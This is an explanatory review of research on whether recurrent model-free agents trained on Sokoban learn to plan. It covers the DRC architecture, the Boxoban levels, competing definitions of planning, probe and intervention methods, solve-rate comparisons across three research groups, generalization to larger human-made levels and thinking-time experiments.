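# Planning in recurrent model-free agents trained on Sokoban

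## The game, the agent and the meanings of "planning"

Sokoban is a puzzle video game that Hiroyuki Imabayashi created in Japan in 1981. Its name means "warehouse keeper", and the player pushes boxes around a walled floor until each one is on a marked square. Computer scientists use it to test planning because a push that looks harmless can make the puzzle unsolvable long before the mistake becomes obvious.

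Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained a neural network to play Sokoban by trial and error (*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, 2019). They gave it neither the rules nor a procedure for looking ahead. They reported that it still solved almost every new level of ordinary difficulty, and more of the difficult levels when it had time to compute before its first move. They took this as a sign that the network had learned to plan.

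Two other groups then trained networks of the same design and studied their internals. At FAR.AI, a research organisation in Berkeley, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, 2024) read the network's intended moves from its internal activity and studied how they change over time. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, 2025) later traced much of the mechanism to particular weights. A group centred on the University of Cambridge worked on the same problem in parallel. Bush, Chung and colleagues (*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) presented what they call the first mechanistic evidence that an agent of this type plans.

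### Sokoban and the Boxoban levels

The player moves one square up, down, left or right. Walking into a box pushes it one square in the same direction if the square beyond it is free. If a wall or another box is there, neither the player nor the box moves. Any box may go on any target, and the level ends when every target has a box on it.

The player can push boxes but not pull them, so some mistakes are permanent. To push a box to the left, the player has to stand on its right. The player can never move a box out of a corner, because walls occupy the squares where the player would have to stand. The player can push a box along a straight wall but not away from it, so the level is lost if no free target lies along that wall. Some errors are harder to see. Pushing a box straight onto the nearest target may block the only corridor through which another box must pass, so the order of the pushes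 also matters.

Sokoban on boards of unlimited size is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the puzzle. On the small boards in these experiments, a standard search algorithm can still find the shortest solution. Taufeeque and colleagues used A\*, which took between a few seconds and 15 minutes per level on one processor. The neural network has to choose each move with a small, fixed amount of computation.

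All three groups trained their agents on Boxoban, a public collection of levels that Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2018) released as *boxoban levels* alongside the DeepMind work. Each level is a 10×10 grid with four boxes and four targets. The outer ring is always wall, which leaves an 8×8 area for play. A program generates the levels at random, so the training set is large and researchers can test networks on new layouts.

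The collection has three grades. The unfiltered grade contains levels as the generator produced them, with 900,000 for training, 100,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. To make the medium grade (450,000 levels for training and 50,000 for validation), Guez and colleagues trained a small one-layer network, erasing its memory after every move. It solved about 95% of the unfiltered levels. They then generated new levels and kept only those that this network failed to solve in ten attempts. For the hard grade, they trained a larger network on unfiltered and medium levels together until it solved about 85%, ran it on a separate batch of medium levels, and kept the first 3,332 that it failed to solve in ten attempts.

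"Hard" therefore means hard for a network of the same family as the one under study. It doesn't directly measure solution length or difficulty for a person, and the unfiltered grade also contains an occasional hard level. The medium grade consists of levels that a network without memory failed, which slants it toward showing an advantage for networks with memory.

### Learning from reward alone

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives rewards and learns to collect more of them. A model-based agent has a model of the environment, which predicts the state and reward that will follow an action, and it runs a planning algorithm on that model before it acts. The designers can supply the model, as they did for DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero. MuZero instead learns its model and uses tree search to try out sequences of moves in it. A model-free agent has no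 such component. Its network takes in observations and outputs actions, and training adjusts the network's weights based on reward.

Some designs in between use model-free training but have a network structure that imitates a planning algorithm such as tree search. Guez and colleagues also left out this structure and used only standard, general-purpose components. The label "model-free" describes only how they built and trained the network. Training could still well produce weights that capture how boxes move if those weights increase reward.

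The training method in all three groups is actor-critic learning. The network has two outputs: a policy π, which gives a probability for each possible move (the actor), and a value v, which estimates the reward still to come (the critic). Later rewards count for less. A reward that arrives k steps from now counts for γ<sup>k</sup> of its size, with γ = 0.97, so a reward 30 steps away counts for about 40%. Thirty steps happens to be the median length of a solution on the unfiltered training levels. After a stretch of play, training changes the policy's weights in the direction

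$$(g_t - v_t)\,\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid x_0,\dots,x_t)$$

where $a_t$ is the move at step t, $x_0,\dots,x_t$ are the observations so far and $g_t$ is the discounted reward that followed, as estimated from the play. If the move turned out better than the critic expected, the first bracket is positive and the move becomes more likely. If it turned out worse, the move becomes less likely. The groups used a version of this method called IMPALA, which plays many games in parallel and corrects for the slightly outdated weights behind some of the play. Each update works on 20 steps at a time, so the training signal can reach back to computation that the network did many moves before the reward came.

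The rewards are +10 for finishing a level, +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, and a small penalty for every step. The scheme comes from *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an earlier DeepMind paper, which gives the reasons for it. Random moves almost never finish a level, so an agent with only the +10 would have hardly anything to learn from, and the +1 gives it an earlier signal. The −1 stops it from collecting points forever by pushing the same box off a target and back on. The step penalty encourages it to finish quickly.

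The size of the per-step penalty differs between papers. The 2017 paper sets it at −0.1. Guez and colleagues write that they follow the 2017 scheme, but their appendix gives −0.01. FAR.AI used −0.1 and the Cambridge group −0.01. A six-step detour loses 0.6 at −0.1 per step, more than half the reward for putting a box on a target, and 0.06 at −0.01. Any habit of taking steps without moving a box is therefore penalized ten times as heavily for one set of agents as for the other.

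### How the network works

The agent's architecture is the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). A DRC(D,N) has D recurrent layers and runs through all of them N times per environment step, which is one move in the game. Each pass through the layers is called a tick. Most of the research concerns DRC(3,3), which has three layers and makes three ticks per step.

The observation first enters an encoder of two convolutional layers. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called the kernel, across the board and computes a weighted sum at each position. The encoder outputs 32 grids, called channels, laid out like the board, so each square has 32 numbers.

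Next come the recurrent layers. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a standard component with a memory that it updates on every pass, and a ConvLSTM is an LSTM whose memory has the layout of an image and whose weights are convolution kernels, here 3×3. Each layer keeps a cell state c, which is its internal store, and a hidden state h, which other parts of the network receive. Both have 32 channels. In FAR.AI's version, which Taufeeque and colleagues set out in full, a layer begins each tick by computing one weighted sum z for each of four gates, which go by the letters i, j, f and o. For a gate g the sum is

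$$z_g = U_g * e + V_g * h_{\text{below}} + R_g * h_{\text{old}} + b_g$$

Here e is the encoded observation, $h_{\text{below}}$ is the output of the layer below at the current tick, and $h_{\text{old}}$ is the layer's own output from the tick before. U, V and R are kernels and b is a constant, and every gate in every layer has its own set. From the four sums the layer computes its gates and then its new states:

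$$
\begin{aligned}
i &= \tanh(z_i), \quad j = \sigma(z_j), \quad f = \sigma(z_f), \quad o = \tanh(z_o)\\
c_{\text{new}} &= f \odot c_{\text{old}} + i \odot j\\
h_{\text{new}} &= o \odot \tanh(c_{\text{new}})
\end{aligned}
$$

The star denotes convolution, ⊙ multiplies two grids entry by entry, σ maps a number into the range from 0 to 1, and tanh maps it into the range from −1 to 1. The four gates have the same inputs. The i gate supplies new content, and j sets how much of it goes into the cell state. The f gate sets how much of the old cell state is kept. The o gate controls what leaves the layer. In the 2019 equations o uses σ, so it can only adjust how much gets through, whereas with FAR.AI's tanh it can also reverse the sign.

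At each tick, the three layers update in order. The first layer has no recurrent layer below it, so it instead receives the third layer's output from the previous tick, through the top-down connection. Each layer has its own weights, which it reuses at every tick. With three layers and three ticks, the network makes nine layer updates in sequence before each move.

A 3×3 kernel moves information one square per update, so the recurrent layers can pass a signal at most nine squares within one step, and a winding route for a box can be longer than that. A shortcut called pool-and-inject spreads information across the whole board quickly. The network takes the mean and maximum of every channel over the board, combines these numbers using learned weights, and feeds the result to every square at the next tick. In the 2019 version, every square gets the same summary, which doesn't indicate where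 on the board something happened. Another input marks the edge of the board with ones and the interior with zeros, because a convolution by itself treats all positions alike.

After the third tick, the network flattens the last layer's grids into one list of numbers and passes it through a layer of 256 units, from which it computes the move probabilities and the value. The original design also feeds in the encoded observation at this point. Because of the flattening, the complete network works on only one board size, although the recurrent part could run on a board of any size.

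FAR.AI's DRC(3,3) has 1,285,125 parameters, about 0.8 million of them in the output layers. The 2019 paper lists 2.04 million for its network. The 2019 team confirmed to Taufeeque and colleagues that the two networks are comparable in size and that some of the printed counts were typographical errors.

The most important feature for planning is that the network carries its cell and hidden states from one step to the next, so computation it hasn't finished by its first move can continue during the second. After five steps, the state has gone through 45 layer updates. A feedforward network has no such memory and must start again from the observation at every move. Because the whole Sokoban board is always visible, the agent doesn't need its memory to track things it can no longer see, and can use it to hold intermediate results, such as an incomplete route.

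### Three sets of agents

The three groups trained their networks separately, and with differences that matter later.

| Agents | Studied by | Observation | Possible actions | Training length | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Guez and colleagues | 80×80 colour image, 8×8 pixels per square | 5 | 1 to 2 billion steps | −0.01 as printed |
| FAR.AI | Taufeeque and colleagues | 10×10 colour image, one pixel per square | 4 | 2.003 billion steps | −0.1 |
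| Cambridge | Bush and colleagues | 8×8 grid, seven yes-or-no entries per square, no outer wall | 5 | 250 million steps | −0.01 |

The Cambridge agent can stand still, but FAR.AI's agent has only the four moves, so it must walk somewhere or bump into something to gain time. The Cambridge agent had an eighth as much training as FAR.AI's, but it still solves 97.3% of unseen unfiltered levels.

Agreement between the groups counts as replication across separately trained networks and different ways of showing the board. It is weaker evidence about neural networks in general, because all the groups studied the same architecture. The two later groups are also not entirely independent, since Adrià Garriga-Alonso of FAR.AI is an author in both.

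Bush and colleagues number the layers from 1 to 3, while Taufeeque and colleagues, in the paper on path channels, number both layers and ticks from 0 to 2. In that paper, L1H17 means channel 17 in the hidden state of the middle layer, which Bush and colleagues would call layer 2.

### What counts as planning

Textbook definitions of planning in reinforcement learning usually require explicit deliberation with a model, in which the agent considers possible future situations and chooses its actions accordingly. A DRC agent does not meet this standard, because nobody built a model into it. Guez and colleagues objected that such definitions focus on the mechanism and neglect its effect, which is foresight. They argued that if a deep network had learned from examples to imitate a planning algorithm almost perfectly, it would seem odd to deny that the network plans merely because no one can identify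 the look-ahead inside it.

Guez and colleagues proposed identifying planning by an agent's behaviour, and named three properties. A planner should generalize to new situations, because it can work out what to do in a position it has never seen, while a system that maps positions directly to answers struggles because there are so many positions. It should learn from relatively little data, since the rules of a game are often easier to learn than the right move in every position. It should also perform better when given more time to think. Researchers can test for all three properties without examining the network's internals. This makes the definition attractive but also weak, because, as Bush and colleagues point out, a network might show the same behaviour by using a complicated set of learned rules of thumb.

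Bush and colleagues' own definition concerns the agent's internal processes. They treat plans as sequences of possible future actions, and say an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them in what it does. This is close to the model-based definition, but the agent can predict consequences without an explicit model. The first and third conditions can be tested fairly directly, by looking for plans in the network's activity, then changing them and observing what the agent does. The second condition is looser, because Bush and colleagues accept the avoidance or improvement of bad plans as evidence of evaluation, and a plan might improve without the network ever assessing it as a whole.

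Taufeeque and colleagues pull apart two things that the word "planning" tends to run together. A plan, for them, is a sequence of future actions. A network causally represents a plan if a simple model m can read it from the network's present state $z_t$, so that for later steps k

$$a_k \approx m(z_t, s_k),$$

where $s_k$ is a possible future state of the game and $a_k$ is the action the agent will take there. In addition, a change to $z_t$ that alters the plan as m reads it must alter the agent's actions to match. Search is a stronger notion. It requires the network to generate several possible plans, whole or partial, evaluate their predicted outcomes and select the one with the highest value.

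A network could meet some of these definitions and not others. Suppose a network sketches one route for each box, extends it a little at every tick, and bends it away from any wall it runs into. It could generalize well and benefit from extra time, so it would do well on the 2019 criteria. It would causally represent a plan. It would probably meet the Cambridge conditions too, if bending a route away from a wall counts as evaluating it. But it would not be searching in the sense of Taufeeque and colleagues, since it never has two rival plans to choose between. The real agents' behaviour alone is not enough to determine whether they do more than this.

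Here, "plan" means a sequence of future actions, and mostly the routes that boxes will take. Taufeeque and colleagues observe that the box movements contain most of the information needed to solve a level, because once the routes and their order are fixed, the player mostly just has to walk to the correct side of the next box.

### Probes, F1 scores and interventions

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations. Bush and colleagues, for example, trained one that takes the 32 cell-state numbers at a single square and predicts whether the next push of a box off that square will go up, down, left or right, or whether there will be no such push. With only 160 parameters, the probe can do little computation of its own, so accurate predictions suggest that the activations already contain the information.

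The usual measure of that success is the F1 score, 2PR/(P+R), where precision P is the share of the probe's positive predictions that are right and recall R is the share of the true cases that it finds. Plain accuracy would be misleading here. If 90 out of 100 squares involve no push, a probe that always predicts "never" is 90% accurate but useless. Its macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five possible answers, is only about 0.19. The Cambridge group reports macro F1, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues pool the answers before computing a single score, so the two groups' figures are not directly comparable.

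An intervention is a deliberate change to a network's activations or weights to test whether behaviour changes as predicted. Researchers need interventions because a probe can detect information that the network holds but never uses. If they alter the activations at a square so that the probe's reading changes from "right" to "up", and the agent then pushes the box up, the plan was influencing the agent's behaviour. But if a random change of similar size has the same effect, the test has shown only that the network is easy to disturb.

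## Scores on new, harder and larger levels

The claim that DRC agents plan was first based on their scores. Guez and colleagues trained the DRC(3,3) and six other networks on the unfiltered Boxoban levels, then measured the share of unseen levels each one solved. Three of the other six had a structure that imitates a planning procedure, so the comparison also tested whether a network needs such a structure to do well at Sokoban.

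| Network | Structure | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | Recurrent convolutional layers | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | Deep convolutional network, no memory | 14% | 96% |
| CNN | Plain convolutional network, no memory | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | Learned model of the game, with imagined play | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM(3,3) | Recurrent layers with a flat memory | 5% | 74% |
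| ATreeC | Tree of predicted states inside the network | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | Repeated value updates across a map | 12% | 56% |

I2A, ATreeC and the VIN all scored lower than the ResNet and the CNN, which are ordinary image-processing networks. I2A, the imagination-augmented agent from DeepMind's 2017 paper, learns a model of the game, uses it to imagine 15 steps from each possible first move, and feeds a summary of these runs to its policy. ATreeC builds a tree of predicted future states, two or three moves deep, and passes their values back to the root. The VIN, or value iteration network, imitates a textbook method that calculates the value of each position by repeatedly passing value back from its neighbours.

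The 84% for I2A comes from a rerun. The 2017 paper reported about 90%, and Guez and colleagues attribute the difference to training, because the original agent had a constant supply of newly generated levels and a pretrained model of the game. Even at 90%, I2A would trail the plain CNN. The team gave the other two networks designed for planning a fair chance. For the VIN, they tried 102 combinations of settings on Sokoban and averaged the five best runs. But the VIN was tiny, with about 60,000 parameters, and its design suits games in which only the player moves. On a 32×32 navigation task, it reached 97% after ten million steps.

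These results are good evidence that a network can play Sokoban well without a built-in planning structure, but weaker evidence that the DRC plans. The ResNet, which has no memory, solves 96% of levels, only three points fewer than the DRC. The gap is much larger early in training, when the DRC solves 80% and the next best network 25%. Fast learning is one of the 2019 criteria for planning, but a network whose structure suits the game will also learn fast. Chung, Anokhin and Krueger (2023) give roughly this explanation for the DRC's lead over other agents in *Thinker*.

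### Layers, repeats and memory

Guez and colleagues also varied the number of layers and ticks while keeping nine layer updates per step. A DRC(9,1), with nine layers that each run once, learned more slowly at first than the DRC(3,3) but ended with a similar score on unfiltered levels. A DRC(1,9), with one layer that runs nine times, did worse. It has only as many weights as a DRC(1,1), and the repetition did not make up for that. When they trained on medium levels instead, the DRC(9,1) scored 94% after a billion steps, against 91.5% for the DRC(3,3).

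The highest score didn't come from repeating the same layers within a step, although that looks more like an iterative planning procedure than running nine different layers once. The layout of the memory mattered more than repeating layers. The LSTM(3,3) in the table also stacks and repeats its layers, but it solved only 74% of the levels. Each of its layers stores a flat list of 200 numbers instead of a grid in the shape of the board.

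The two networks in the ResNet comparison differ in depth and layer type as well as in memory. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of memory by training Sokoban agents built from DRC-style layers with and without a state that carries over to the next step. Each layer ran once per step, and the versions used roughly equal computation per step. With the carried state, performance stopped improving at two to four layers. Without it, returns were lower at every computing budget, and extra depth kept helping, up to 16 layers at the largest budget. This fits the idea that a network with memory spreads one long computation over several moves, though the returns alone can't show what it is computing.

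### Fewer levels, more boxes

An agent can't score highly on new levels simply by memorizing boards. Guez and colleagues made the test stricter by training on fewer levels (900,000, 10,000 or 1,000). With 10,000 training levels, the DRC(3,3)'s solve rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on its training levels, while the smaller DRC(1,1)'s was 33.5 points lower. The larger network overfitted less even though it has more capacity to memorize. The pattern was similar when the team trained both networks to imitate an expert player rather than to learn from reward.

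The networks trained on 1,000 levels solved a smaller share of levels, even among those they had trained on. Guez and colleagues suggest that a large set always contains some easy levels, which give an agent its first successes and help it learn to solve harder ones. With a small set, the agent may never find a solution to learn from.

Rules of thumb might explain the small gap. A convolution applies the same weights at every square, so one level supplies many examples of local situations, such as a box beside a wall, and 10,000 levels may be plenty for learning what to do in them. But the DRC(1,1) shares its weights across the board in the same way and still has the large gap, so the additional layers and ticks must also contribute. They might let the network work out routes, or they might only let it take a wider area of the board into account when it applies its rules.

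The team also tested the networks on levels with more than the four boxes they had trained on, on a board of the same size. With seven boxes, the DRC(3,3) lost 3.5 points and still solved over 90%, while the DRC(1,1) lost 18.5 points and fell below 80%. I2A had lost 34% in the same test in 2017. Bush and colleagues later examined examples of the Cambridge agent playing levels with five and six boxes, and found that the plans they decoded still connected boxes to targets. They argue that a procedure that searches for routes between boxes and targets should extend easily to more boxes. A rule that moves each box toward some free target should also extend easily, as long as the boxes don't get in each other's way. With seven boxes on an 8×8 playing area they often will, so the DRC(3,3)'s small loss is more impressive than the number of boxes alone suggests.

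### Harder levels and a replication

Guez and colleagues compared their network with explicit search on hard levels. Their DRC(9,1), trained on medium levels, solved 80% of the hard set in under 48 minutes. They also ran Levin tree search, an algorithm that uses a trained policy to decide which sequences of moves to explore first. Guided by a DRC(1,1), it solved 94% but took ten hours. If both ran on all 3,332 hard levels, the network took under a second per level and the search about 11 seconds. The search solved many levels that the DRC(9,1) could not, even though a much smaller network guided it, so the DRC(9,1)'s computation before each move falls well short of a thorough search.

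Taufeeque and colleagues at FAR.AI trained their own DRC(3,3) and ResNet on unfiltered levels and tested them at several points in training. The figures are for the networks they then chose to study.

| Training steps | DRC(3,3), unfiltered | ResNet, unfiltered | DRC(3,3), medium | ResNet, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 95.4% | 87.8% | 47.9% | 18.6% |
| 500 million | 97.9% | 93.1% | 66.6% | 39.7% |
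| 1 billion | 99.2% | 95.4% | 70.4% | 50.0% |
| 2 billion | 99.3% | 97.9% | 76.6% | 59.4% |

Over the second billion training steps, the DRC improved by only one level on the 1,000 unfiltered test levels. By then the two networks' scores differed by 1.4 points on unfiltered levels and 17 points on medium levels. Part of the larger gap may come from how the medium levels were selected, which favours networks with memory. The FAR.AI agent's 76.6% on medium levels is not directly comparable with the 2019 team's best score of 95%, because the 2019 team trained on medium levels for that score and the FAR.AI agent trained only on unfiltered ones.

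The original results were hard to replicate. Chung and colleagues' earlier DRC(3,3) baseline learned considerably more slowly than the original and peaked at a lower score. Taufeeque and colleagues spent more time on the problem and obtained learning curves compatible with the 2019 ones for the DRC(3,3) and the ResNet, training each five times. Their DRC(1,1) did not match, and its score varied widely during training. They stress that the training update must use the difference between the actual and the expected reward without rescaling it across a batch, which is a common practice. The high scores therefore depend on the training method as well as the architecture.

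### Later agents, with and without a model

The strongest competitor to the DRC in speed of learning is Thinker, an agent from Chung and colleagues that learns an explicit model of the game. It can try out 19 imagined moves in the model before each real one, and it learns by reinforcement which moves to imagine and when to start again from the current position. After 20 million frames of real play, Thinker solved 88% of levels, against 80% for the DRC in the original paper. After 50 million, it solved 95%, against 93%. The other agents in the comparison, including MuZero and another model-based agent, DreamerV3, solved 45% or less.

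Thinker's lead is small, and it uses about 20 times as many agent steps and also has to train a model. The same learning algorithm without the model solved only 56.7% of levels after 50 million frames, so the model clearly helps an ordinary network, but the DRC gets most of the same benefit without one.

MuZero scored low in that comparison because it was still early in training. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, tuned MuZero for Sokoban and reached 97%. They then removed parts of its search to find out what search contributed. On Sokoban, a search tree only two moves deep was enough for reasonable performance. Across their tasks, search helped mostly during training, by giving the policy better targets and better games to learn from. Search at test time strongly improved performance on only two tasks, 9×9 Go and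 a control problem called Acrobot.

MuZero has a search procedure, but once trained it can play Sokoban almost as well with little or no search. A policy that has learned which moves tend to be good is enough for most levels. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that Sokoban seems to require careful reasoning but may not fully test an agent's ability to do it. If so, a score of 97% or 99% on ordinary levels can't establish that an agent such as the DRC looks ahead when it chooses a move.

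More recent work has not clearly surpassed the DRC on the same benchmark. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, by Taufeeque and colleagues, still describes the DRC(3,3) as the best model-free agent on Sokoban and a rival to MuZero. HalfWeg, a hierarchy of six policies in *Solving Sokoban using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Landmarks* (2025), solves 13% of unseen Boxoban levels when its top policy runs only once. This condition is much harder than the one the DRC faces, because the DRC computes again before every move and HalfWeg's solutions average 65 steps.

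Rusch, Seyde and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Actor*, trained a small transformer that applies one block of weights up to 16 times, stopping when its choice of move settles. It clearly beat a DRC(3,3) on unfiltered levels with about half as many parameters. However, they had modified that DRC to keep no memory between steps, to match their own agent. The result shows that repeated computation within a single step can be very effective, but not that the new agent is better than the original DRC. Rusch and colleagues say that they prioritized controlled comparisons over record scores.

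### Larger boards and human-made levels

Levels that need longer solutions than any in training are a better test. Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026) give a formal reason in *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, where they treat a policy as a program whose running time is limited by a function of its input length n. They prove that if g(n) grows more slowly than t(n)/log t(n), there are problems for which the best policy limited to time g(n) does as well as an optimal policy on every training task, but arbitrarily worse on infinitely many longer tasks. An optimal policy for these problems needs running time on the order of t(n). They attribute this gap to the limited policy learning heuristics that happen to fit the training tasks, because it has too little time to carry out the right algorithm.

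The theorem shows that such problems exist, but it doesn't show that Sokoban is one of them. It does mean that an agent could score perfectly on levels like those in training by using heuristics that fail on longer ones. In their experiments, which include a grid game about carrying boxes to targets, networks that repeated their computation usually generalized better to longer tasks than feedforward networks did.

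To run the DRC on boards of other sizes, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced its fixed-size output layer with a much simpler readout. They first trained four probes on the last recurrent layer, one for each move. At every square, the probe for "up", say, estimates whether the agent's next move will be up. This gives a grid of estimates $p_a$ for each move a, and the readout condenses each grid into one score:

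$$s_a = 1.21\,\operatorname{mean}(p_a) - 0.06\,\max(p_a) + 0.21\,\operatorname{pos}(p_a) + b_a$$

Here pos is the share of squares with a positive estimate, and $b_a$ is a constant for each move. The readout depends mostly on the average, which can be taken over a board of any size. Without retraining the recurrent layers, Taufeeque and colleagues fitted these seven numbers on 3,000 Boxoban levels to make the readout's moves match those of the original output layer. The moves matched 83% of the time on those levels and 77.9% of the time on medium validation levels.

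They then ran the modified agent on a large set of Sokoban levels from a public website, with a limit of 1,000 steps per level.

| Size of level | Solved |
|---|---|
| Both sides over 10 squares | 64 of 484 (13%) |
| One side over 10 squares | 38 of 203 (19%) |
| Neither side over 10 squares | 221 of 486 (45%) |

The levels the agent solved include some of 18×21 and 14×27 squares, almost four times the area of a training board. It could not have solved these using a table of answers for 10×10 boards or any rule that depends on where the outer wall usually is. So the recurrent layers contain something that works well beyond the training conditions. Taufeeque and colleagues later changed certain weights, which enabled the agent to solve a 40×40 level.

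The agent's success rate varied widely across the 23 collections. It solved 87% of the levels in "Dimitri & Yorick", a children's set with small boards and at most five boxes, but 31% of "Microban" and 2.5% of "XSokoban". It solved no levels in six of the collections, even with up to 128 extra steps of computation before its first move. Taufeeque and colleagues also found those collections difficult.

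Size alone does not explain the shortfall. "Nabokosmos" is one of the six, and none of its 40 levels has both sides over 10 squares. People often design Sokoban levels around a trick, such as having to push a box away from its target to make room for another, and a random generator seldom produces many such levels. It is hard to say how much of the shortfall is due to the network itself, because the readout disagrees with the original output layer on more than a fifth of moves on medium levels, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

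One failure happened on a medium training level with two boxes on the right-hand side of the board and a target nearby. The agent pushes one box onto the target, pushes it off again, puts the other box there, and repeats this indefinitely. The +1 for pushing a box onto the target and the −1 for pushing it off cancel out, and each step subtracts 0.1, so the agent's total reward keeps falling.

Taufeeque and colleagues compare this to Sussman's anomaly, a problem that the computer scientist Gerald Sussman described in 1973. Suppose block C is on block A, block B stands beside them, and the task is to build a tower with A on B and B on C. A program that completes one goal before it considers the next gets stuck. If it puts A on B first, it has to take A off again to move B onto C. If it puts B on C first, it buries A. The solution is to interleave the two goals by moving C to the table, then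 B onto C, then A onto B.

The Sokoban agent seems to fail in a similar way, by planning each box's route to the target separately when the two boxes need different targets. Taufeeque and colleagues say that such cases are rare and that the network usually handles dependencies between boxes correctly, but they don't give a count. The example shows that the agent can assign two boxes to the same target and fail to correct the mistake, no matter how many steps it has.

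## Thinking-time tests: what extra computation before the first move does

A solve rate reflects both what training has fixed in the weights and what the network computes during a level. To isolate the second part, Guez and colleagues gave networks already trained on unfiltered levels extra time to compute before acting. At the start of each test level, they replaced up to ten of the agent's actions with a no-op, an action that has no effect. During these thinking steps, the board and the weights stay the same, and only the cell and hidden states change. For a DRC(3,3), ten thinking steps add 90 layer updates before the first move.

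A network without memory, such as the ResNet, can't benefit from extra computation before the first move. A recurrent network might, or it might just repeat itself or drift.

### Results from the three groups

Guez and colleagues ran five DRC networks on the same 5,000 medium levels, and the extra steps raised the solve rate by about five percentage points. A fully connected LSTM with one layer and one tick did not improve. The researchers concluded that the DRC networks had learned a strategy they refine through a series of identical steps, and therefore met one of the 2019 criteria for planning. The LSTM result shows that the procedure doesn't help every network with a memory. But this LSTM is a weak control, because LSTMs with a flat memory play Sokoban much worse and may have no plan worth refining.

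FAR.AI's agent has no action for standing still, so Taufeeque and colleagues gave it thinking time by repeatedly showing it the first observation and discarding the moves it chose. Six thinking steps raised its solve rate on medium levels by 4.7 points, but the rate dropped slightly beyond 16 steps. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* reports the same 4.7-point gain for ten repeats of the first observation. Six steps is better supported, because the earlier paper also sorts the levels by outcome at six steps, which gives a net gain of 4.64 points. The ten may come from the 2019 test, which the later paper discusses at that point.

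Bush and colleagues gave the Cambridge agent between zero and five thinking steps on 1,000 medium and 1,000 hard levels. It did better with thinking time on both sets. They also tested two DRCs of other shapes, each trained for 100 million steps.

| Network | Thinking steps | Effect on medium levels |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, DRC | up to 10 | about 5 points more solved |
| DeepMind, fully connected LSTM | up to 10 | no improvement |
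| FAR.AI, DRC(3,3) | 6 | 4.7 points more solved |
| Cambridge, DRC(9,1) | 5 | 5.3% of levels newly solved |
| Cambridge, DRC(1,9) | 5 | 0.8% of levels newly solved |

### Which levels benefit

Six thinking steps improved the results of FAR.AI's agent overall but made them worse on some levels. Of all the medium levels, the agent solved 6.87% only with the thinking steps and 2.23% only without them. It solved another 18.98% either way but got a higher return with the steps, meaning it used fewer moves, and 5.26% either way but with a lower return. It solved about half the levels with the same return either way, and 16.5% remained unsolved. The agent therefore solved about 29% of the levels it had failed without thinking steps, and failed about 3% of those it had solved.

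Taufeeque and colleagues grouped the levels by the number of thinking steps at which the agent first solved them, and used A\* search to find the length of each level's shortest solution. Levels that needed more thinking steps had longer solutions on average. The team's smaller network, DRC(1,1), also solved more levels with thinking time, but the solutions to these additional levels did not get longer as the number of steps rose. Extra thinking time seems to help the larger network solve levels with longer solutions more than it helps the smaller one.

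On the rescued levels without thinking time, the agent typically places its first box on a target about four steps too early, and much earlier than it does on an average level. This earns a reward of +1 but can block another box's path. With six thinking steps, the agent places the first box later and solves the level. Taufeeque and colleagues call the behaviour without thinking time myopic.

They also point out that even without thinking time, the agent takes more than six steps on average to place its first box. It has therefore already done six steps' worth of computation by then, so they infer that the additional time produces a more complete solution rather than just delaying one bad placement. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because a push can make a level unsolvable well before any box reaches a target.

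In one example, thinking time lets the agent solve a level it otherwise fails. The shortest solution pushes box A to target a, then B to b, then C to c. Without thinking time, the agent starts by pushing C one square to the right. It then tries to push A to a, which cuts B off from b and makes the level unsolvable. After six thinking steps, it starts by pushing A to a, which leaves room to push B to b and then C to c.

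In another level, which has a fourth box D, thinking leads the agent to choose a slower order, though it still solves the level. Without thinking time, it pushes C part of the way, puts A and then B on their targets, pushes C onto c on the way back down, and finishes with D. After six thinking steps, it starts with B and then has to go back for A before it can deal with C and D.

In a third level, the agent without thinking time walks back and forth between the same few squares before it pushes anything. With thinking time, it goes straight to the first box. The agent can evidently gain some thinking time by moving around, which would explain many of the levels it solves in fewer moves after thinking.

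The reward scheme helps explain why FAR.AI's agent doesn't wait at the start of every level. Six idle steps reduce its reward by 0.6 points. Finishing a level instead of failing it adds at most about 25 points, counting the rewards for boxes and the penalties for playing on until the time limit. The agent trains on unfiltered levels and fails only 0.7% of the unfiltered test levels, so preventing every failure would add less than 0.2 points per level on average. Waiting increases the average reward only if the agent can do it selectively, or if it replaces moves that the agent would have wasted anyway.

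### When the effect appears in training

Taufeeque and colleagues measured the effect throughout training as the solve rate with eight thinking steps minus the rate with none. Most of the effect appeared within the first 70 million steps of training, about 3.5% of the run, and it grew slightly until 200 million. After that it held steady on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones, even as the agent's overall score kept rising.

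The team tentatively attributes the decline to the network learning better rules of thumb for when to think on medium levels, which makes it less myopic by default and less reliant on forced thinking. A simpler cause may also contribute, since the agent failed about 52% of medium levels after 100 million training steps but only 23% after two billion. If thinking time let the agent solve a constant share of the levels it would otherwise fail, the effect in percentage points would shrink as failures became rarer. The agent fails more hard levels, so the effect could last longer there. Comparing the share of failures that thinking time fixes at each stage of training would help separate the two explanations.

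The Cambridge group saved a copy of its agent every million training steps for the first 50 million. During this period, the agent became able to solve additional medium levels when given five thinking steps, at about the same time as it developed internal plans the group could decode. The group's measure counts levels the agent solves only with the extra thinking steps, but doesn't subtract levels it solves only without them. Counted this way, the gain for FAR.AI's final agent would be 6.87% instead of 4.64%.

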